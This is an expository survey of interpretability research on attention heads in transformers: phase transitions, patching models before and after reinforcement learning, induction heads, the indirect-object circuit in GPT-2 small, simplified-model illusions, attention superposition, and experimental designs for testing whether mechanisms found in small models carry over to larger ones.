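Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, trained a single softmax head to output the previous token at each position. The first layer of an induction circuit also copies the previous token. With fewer than about 300 training sequences, the trained head attended to all positions equally. With more, it attended to the previous token, and the loss dropped sharply. According to their theory, the two patterns are separate minima of an effective loss, and more data deepens the copying minimum until it is lower than the uniform-attention minimum. The best solution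 then jumps to copying. A linear head changed gradually instead. The amount of data needed for the jump grows roughly as $L \ln^2 L$ with the sequence length $L$.

Lavie and colleagues compared separate models, each trained on a fixed amount of data, so the jump they found is between models rather than during training. But an agent trained with PPO collects new data in every round, so the amount of data and the training time increase together in a single run, and an abrupt change could depend on either.

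*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tracked attention during training. Its one-layer model learned to predict the next token in random sequences where one token made up 75% of the text. At first the embeddings and output vectors grew along a single direction while attention hardly changed. This fits the gradient derived above, because all the parameters start close to zero. Both $u_c - \bar u$ and $v_j - o$ are then tiny, and the gradient for the attention scores is even smaller because it contains their product.

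Between about steps 350 and 550, attention to the most frequent token rose for every attending token. The rarer tokens then began to attend to it less, because their embeddings had moved away from its embedding. After that, the embeddings spread in a new direction, and the cycle began again with the next most frequent token. Chen and colleagues saw similar rises and falls when they trained the model on ordinary text. The model has no residual connection, so the stages may look different in a standard transformer.

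Wang and colleagues suspected that overfitting caused the peak and decline they saw in supervised training. Chen and colleagues' result offers another explanation, because they derive a rise and fall for unlimited data, where overfitting is impossible. But their explanation depends on some tokens being more frequent than others, so it can't explain differences in attention between numbers in the sorting task, where every list contains each number exactly once.

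A head can carry out a reinforcement-learning rule without learning from rewards, as the heads that Liang and Lai trained to imitate SARSA did. Neither the course of training nor the computation in the finished head is enough to support a claim about the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Exchanging parts before and after reinforcement learning

If a model goes through reinforcement learning after earlier training, a researcher can compare the versions from before and after reinforcement learning by patching. This means running one version and replacing some of its internal values with the other version's values on the same input. If putting the earlier version's values into the later version removes the improvement, the later version depends on the difference between those values.

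Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with the Qwen3 language models in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. These models have a thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before the answer, and a non-thinking mode, in which the prompt already contains an empty block where the reasoning would go. Zhu and colleagues trained three of the models in non-thinking mode with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same question instead of using a critic. On 90 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Before this training, the same model scored 0.74 in thinking mode.

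The gain could reflect new ways of solving problems or a partial return to the thinking mode the model already had. Zhu and colleagues ran the original model on the same text in both modes and found eight directions in each layer that capture the main differences between the modes. As the trained model wrote answers, they replaced its activity along these directions with the original model's, which removed 75% of the improvement. The reverse exchange gave the original model a considerable part of the gain.

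Zhu and colleagues also patched individual attention heads. A small set of heads keeps the model in non-thinking mode by attending to the empty block, and the change from reinforcement learning passes through these same heads. They conclude that much of the training changed how the model used abilities it already had.

Enlarging the update supports the same conclusion. Multiplying the weight changes from training by a factor above 1 raised accuracy in non-thinking mode to as much as 0.72, close to the 0.74 of thinking mode. At a factor of 3, 51% of the answers contained a marker that closes a block of reasoning, although no such block was open. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 non-thinking answers. However, the factors were chosen on the same 90 problems, and large factors take the model far from anything it encountered in training.

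Patching shows where in the network this reinforcement learning had its effect. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning was needed to produce that effect, because supervised training on long, reflective answers might have changed the same heads.

The same exchange is simpler with a one-head agent. A researcher could train it on correct answers, save a copy, continue training with rewards, and run both versions on every list. Giving the earlier version the later version's attention weights tests whether the head's new pattern is enough to produce the new behaviour. The reverse exchange tests whether the later version needs that pattern. If neither exchange has much effect, the change is probably in the value vectors or the output layer. If both exchanges ruin the agent's accuracy, the attention weights and the rest of the network have probably adapted to each other, and the researcher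 learns little about either. Exchanging whole vectors works only between versions of the same network, because independently trained networks can use different coordinates for the same information.

### A control plan for a small agent

The sorting task is small enough that a researcher can vary the training method and keep everything else fixed. The groups trained by each method should have the same architecture, width and list length, and for each seed they should all start from identical weights. The researcher should also choose the measurements in advance, such as the order score, how often the agent picks the largest gap compared with choosing a correct swap at random, and the effect of overwriting the attention weights.

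The comparison should train the same network on all correct swaps, using the loss $-\log\Pi$ so that the model is free to choose among them. If every list came with one designated answer, such as the leftmost correct swap, the model would learn a rule that the reward doesn't contain. A target that spreads probability evenly over the correct swaps would also add a requirement beyond the reward, though it may better match PPO with a strong entropy bonus.

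One supervised group should learn from lists drawn at random. Each model in a second supervised group should be paired with a PPO agent and learn from the recorded lists that agent acted on, in the same order, 1,024 per round. The paired model then sees the same inputs as the agent at the same point in training, including the many nearly sorted lists, but learns from correct answers instead of rewards.

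Another test is to train the same architecture on the same reward with a second algorithm. Plain policy gradient is the closest alternative to PPO and shows whether clipping, the entropy bonus and the shared critic matter. Q-learning is a more demanding comparison because it has to predict actual returns, whereas PPO only requires the correct swaps to have the highest logits. Returns are equal for all correct swaps, so under Q-learning those swaps should end up with the same logit, and a preference for the largest gap should weaken or disappear. If the preference remained strong in an accurate Q-learning agent, it would probably come from the limits of the one-head architecture.

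Changing the reward would help test whether it shapes the attention row. Rewarding the agent after every swap that removes an inversion would show whether the delay in reward matters. A second variant could reward the agent as soon as 1, 2 and 3 occupy the first three places in any order. The agent would then have to separate small numbers from large ones, but the reward would not depend on the order within each group. If the reward shapes the attention row, the row should still separate the two groups, but the share of within-group pairs in the correct order should average 50% across seeds.

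A researcher can freeze the head's attention scores by computing them from fixed query and key matrices and a frozen copy of the embeddings, while the rest of the network continues to learn. Fixing the matrices alone is not enough, because the embeddings can still change, which changes the scores. Freezing the scores at their random starting values tests whether the agent needs to learn them at all, and freezing them after supervised training tests whether reinforcement learning has to change them.

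If 80% of the agents in one group develop an ordered row and 50% in another, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires about 40 seeds per group. Seven groups would need 280 agents, fewer than the 475 that Bhalla and colleagues trained. Each group's learning rate should be tuned with equal effort. Because more accurate agents tended to have more ordered rows, the groups should be compared at equal accuracy as well as after equal training.

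| Outcome | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Supervised agents trained on random lists develop the same row and the same preference for large gaps | The architecture and the task are enough to produce the mechanism, and rewards are not needed |
| Supervised agents develop it only on the lists that PPO agents visited | The choice of states produces it |
| Agents develop it under both PPO and plain policy gradient, but no supervised group does, even with matched lists | Learning from rewards produces it, at least in this task |
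| Only PPO agents develop it | Clipping, the entropy bonus or the shared critic is responsible, and removing them one at a time can show which |
| It disappears when the critic has its own network | Predicting returns shaped the head |
| The row separates only the numbers that the reward distinguishes | The reward determines what the head learns to order |
| Agents sort equally well with scores frozen after supervised training | Reinforcement learning does not have to change where the head attends |
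| The groups differ after equal training but not at equal accuracy | The training method affects how fast the agent learns, with no sign that it changes the mechanism |

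## Whether findings carry over to larger models

Even a well-controlled result about a one-head agent describes only that agent. Whether the result also holds for a model with hundreds of heads depends on what a researcher expects to find in the larger model.

- An exact circuit carries over if the larger model has the same kinds of components, connected in the same way.
- A type of operation carries over if the larger model does the same thing with its inputs, such as finding an earlier match and copying what followed. It may use different components to do so.
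- A method of analysis carries over if it still gives correct answers about the larger model. For heads in later layers, tables built from token embeddings alone miss whatever earlier layers have added.
- A limit on what a model can compute carries over to every model that meets the conditions of the proof. The bound on induction applies to one-layer models of any width, but not to models with two layers.

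### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer, attention-only models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for them in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

Suppose a text contains "red fox" and later "red" again. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds a record of "red" to the position of "fox". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "red" matches this record, so the head attends to "fox" and raises that token's logit.

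In large models with feed-forward layers, Olsson and colleagues could not trace this circuit through the matrices, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. They counted a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made that token more likely. This test can detect the operation but does not show which circuit performs it. In GPT-2, they saw evidence of a second circuit for the same operation. In that circuit, an early head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

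"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" hypothesizes that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The paper measures this ability as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At 0.4, the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same stretch, but other useful heads might have formed then too.

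A change to the architecture gave better evidence. Olsson and colleagues made induction possible without an earlier layer by mixing each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. If induction drives the improvement, one-layer models with these keys should show it, and they did. In two-layer models, the improvement came earlier than it did without these keys. The one-layer bound does not apply to models with these keys.

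In small models, they also removed heads one at a time. Almost all the in-context learning of the attention-only models came from induction heads. They had no such ablations for the full-scale models, because the cost of a complete set grows faster than the model. Their own assessment of the evidence reflects this:

| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
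| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences and also matched more abstract patterns. For example, when the text repeated a sentence in translation, one head attended to the matching word in the other language. Such examples make the hypothesis plausible for large models, but they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning these heads perform.

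### The claim in 2025 and 2026

Induction heads have turned up in many models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a strong one in each of eight small open models. The best head in each model put between 0.87 and 0.98 of its attention on the right token, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all the induction heads from language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their prediction of synthetic token sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

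The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning has held up less well. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct answers. A head scored higher the more this restored the right answer.

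Heads that score highly on either the induction or the function-vector measure also tend to score fairly highly on the other, so removing induction heads can remove some function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then reduced accuracy on new tasks about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still seriously reduced accuracy. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally, so a researcher who had studied only that model would have overestimated the role of induction heads in the larger ones.

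Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much loss falls along a text, while Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured accuracy after ten worked examples. When Yin and Steinhardt also measured this fall in loss, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models, though the gap narrowed with size. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head affected the fall in loss no more than removing random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier ablations.

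Induction heads might still be necessary during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change later, but they saw no change in the other direction. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether a model needs the induction stage. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with no training signal from the 31.7% of tokens it could have predicted by induction. By the end, its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. In a shorter control run, ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens left this ability almost unchanged.

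On 34 tasks in which the answer had to come from the model's own knowledge, the model trained without the copying signal averaged 19.5% with ordinary prompts, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. So this kind of learning does not require strong induction heads to form suddenly. However, the altered model still developed some weaker induction heads, and the main comparison used one seed for each kind of training.

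In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used prompts for which copying and combining information give different answers. The prompts define endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The model sees "big one zud = zud-or-um" and has to name many big wugs. Copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um", while applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer and eight the correct one. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred, since a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters copied and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion did not.

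In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues continued training a small model with a penalty that almost stopped ten copy-favouring heads from attending to the conflicting ending. The model still never produced the correct word, so copying was not suppressing an ability it already had. Knowing how a small model copies helps explain the wrong answers here, but not how other models arrive at the right ones.

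### When the larger model has a different circuit

A small model can also learn a circuit that is useful only for its training task. In one informal experiment, attention-only models learned to continue a random block of six letters that repeats four times. Some heads found letters that were unlikely to come next and lowered their logits. Ruling out three of six equally likely letters doubles the probability of each of the others, but ruling out three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 changes almost nothing, so an ordinary language model would gain little from learning such heads. The direct path also made the model less likely to repeat the current letter, whereas in a language model it mostly represents which words commonly follow each other.

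The task of naming the indirect object allows a closer comparison, because researchers have analysed it in both a minimal model and a language model. Adhikari's minimal model needed two heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, which has 144. If Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands someone a drink, the circuit names Mary as the recipient in three main steps:

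1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Two induction heads contribute by a different route. They serve as pointers here, not to predict the next word.
2. At the end of the sentence, other heads attend to the second "John" and pass this record to the queries of the name-mover heads, which makes them attend less to "John".
3. The name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

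The two-head model and GPT-2 small both copy names and discount the repeated one. The two-head model does this by subtracting the repeated name from the output, while GPT-2 small directs attention away from it before copying. Adhikari's two-layer model is closer to GPT-2 small in this respect, because its first layer also influences where the second head attends.

GPT-2 small also has parts with no counterpart in the minimal model. Some heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues suspect limits the loss from confident mistakes. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads, backup heads took over the copying, so the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%. They suspect the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. A researcher who didn't know about the backups might have concluded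 that the name movers did very little.

To test their account, they replaced all activity outside the circuit, except in the feed-forward layers, with its average on sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit preserved 87% of the original logit difference. They also predicted that repeating "Mary" would cause errors, since the circuit relies on finding the duplicated name. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%.

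But the account is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, the largest gap they found was 87% of the original logit difference. The exact circuit also did not carry over to GPT-2 medium, a model from the same family about three times as large. A first look at that model showed that a few heads had most of the direct influence on the answer, but not all of these attended to the names.

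### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify a trained model to describe it, for instance by keeping only the directions in which its vectors vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such simplified versions still behave like the original on new kinds of input.

Friedman and colleagues trained their bracket models on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had two layers with one head each, feed-forward layers and a width of 32. The second layer's head learned to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, the stack-like pattern that most of Wen and colleagues' models lacked. Friedman and colleagues then collected this head's queries and keys on 1,000 training strings and kept only their main directions.

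With just four directions left, the simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. The main directions partly encoded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That rough distinction was probably enough for familiar arrangements, while new ones depended on details that varied less in the training data.

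Another simplification put all of the second head's attention on the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on new arrangements, but it was slightly more accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. A researcher relying on the simplified model would therefore have overestimated the original's accuracy on those strings.

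A similar problem appeared in models with four layers and four heads per layer, trained to predict the next character of Java code. The largest mismatch came from simplifying one head with an induction pattern. When the next character belonged to a name that had already appeared in the code, the simplified and original models agreed 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% of the time on other programming languages.

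These simplified models share nearly all their weights with the original, but a separately trained minimal model shares none with the larger model it stands for. Solving the same training task is therefore even weaker evidence that the minimal and larger models will agree on unfamiliar inputs.

### When one function is spread over several heads

Each head discussed so far has a describable function, even in GPT-2 small. But a model may spread one function over several heads, none of which performs it alone. Researchers call this attention superposition. It differs from having several complete copies of a head, as with the backup name movers.

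Anthropic's interpretability team looked for it in an 18-layer language model and published preliminary results in 2025. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained a second network to reproduce the effect of an attention layer using 100,000 features, each of which detects some property of a token and moves that information to other positions. The attention pattern of feature $f$ is a weighted sum of the patterns $A^{(h)}$ of the layer's heads:

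$$A^{(f)} = \sum_h c_{f,h}\,A^{(h)}$$

Jermyn and colleagues compared this unrestricted version with one in which each feature could use only one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce the layer equally well, and its features were harder to interpret. They treat the result as moderate evidence that functions are spread over heads. But the unrestricted version also had more freedom to fit the data, which may explain some of its advantage.

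They also found signs that features are spread across layers. They trained one network to represent what the heads in layers 4 and 10 carry together, and compared it with a separate network for each layer. The joint network needed roughly half as many active features for the same error. They could not yet explain why the heads attend where they do.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as superposition. *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* discusses an earlier example in which one head predicts an answer and a second head cancels the prediction when it is wrong. The researchers who studied that example saw it as two simple functions combining into a more complicated one, since each head had a clear task.

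A layer with one head can't spread a function over several heads, because the sum above has only one term. Every feature must use the same attention pattern, multiplied by a constant. Jermyn and colleagues often saw features that attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Two heads can produce this combination by subtraction, but one head can't, because its softmax weights are never negative. The clear division of labour in a one-head model is therefore a result of its design, and is not evidence that larger models divide work as clearly. A single head may also combine tasks that a larger model would give to separate heads. A model with one head in each of two layers could still spread a function across layers.

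Ablation is also harder to interpret when a behaviour is spread across several heads. Suppose four heads each add 0.5 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer, and nothing else affects it. Removing any one of them leaves a difference of 1.5, so the model still answers correctly. Someone who tested the heads separately and recorded only accuracy would conclude that none of them mattered, although removing all four would leave the model with no preference for the right answer.

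The number of heads that perform the same function also depends on what else the model contains. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one test, ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads, while models with an added component for copying had four. Yang and colleagues blocked attention to the words that decided the model's answer and found no set of five heads that accounted for most of the effect.

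### Adding one part at a time

Comparing a minimal model directly with a language model changes the size, data and training all at once, so a mismatch is hard to trace. A researcher can instead enlarge the minimal model in small steps:

1. State the mechanism as a prediction about an intervention, and test it on the minimal model across many seeds.
2. Add one part: a second head, a second layer or a feed-forward layer. Keep the task, data and training method the same. As a control, train a wider model with about as many extra parameters but without the new part.
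3. Before training, write down how the result of the intervention should change, and which result would count against the mechanism.
4. Repeat the same intervention on the enlarged model, first on each head separately and then on all the heads together.
5. Compare the models on familiar inputs and on inputs unlike those in training.
6. If the prediction holds, add the next part. If it fails, find out what replaced the old mechanism before going further.

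The model of Gross and colleagues names the largest of four numbers. On the list 5, 12, 41, 3, adding 40 to the score of 12 should move about 98% of the attention to 12 and change the answer. If the model had two heads that divided the copying equally, with the same scores as before, raising the score in only one head would make that head copy 12 while the other still copied 41. The logits for 12 and 41 would end up about 10.7 and 11.0 above the average of the others, almost a tie. Raising the score in both heads should make the model answer 12. If one head did all the copying, raising the score in that head alone would be enough, and raising it in the other would do nothing.

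| Added part | Prediction if the mechanism survives | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Second head | Overwriting the scores in both heads changes the answer to 12 | The model still answers 41 |
| Feed-forward layer | Attention still rises steeply with the size of the number, and overwriting it still works | Attention is nearly uniform and the model is just as accurate |
| Second layer | Overwriting the scores in both layers changes the answer to 12 | The answer changes unpredictably, because positions now hold information from several numbers |

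In the smallest model that *Reading Without a Reader* covers, removing the feed-forward part of the layer containing the top induction head reduced in-context copying by 2.16 on the measure used, while removing the head itself reduced it by 1.41. An account of copying based only on the head would leave out a component with at least as large an effect.

After these steps, the researcher can look for the same operation in a pretrained language model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for investigating individual heads in such models, which could help find candidates. The researcher should then remove the candidates together, compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads, and check whether other heads have compensated. If the mechanism survived every earlier addition to the small model but is absent from the pretrained model,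 the added parts alone are unlikely to explain its absence. Training the enlarged small model on ordinary text would show whether the training data explain it.
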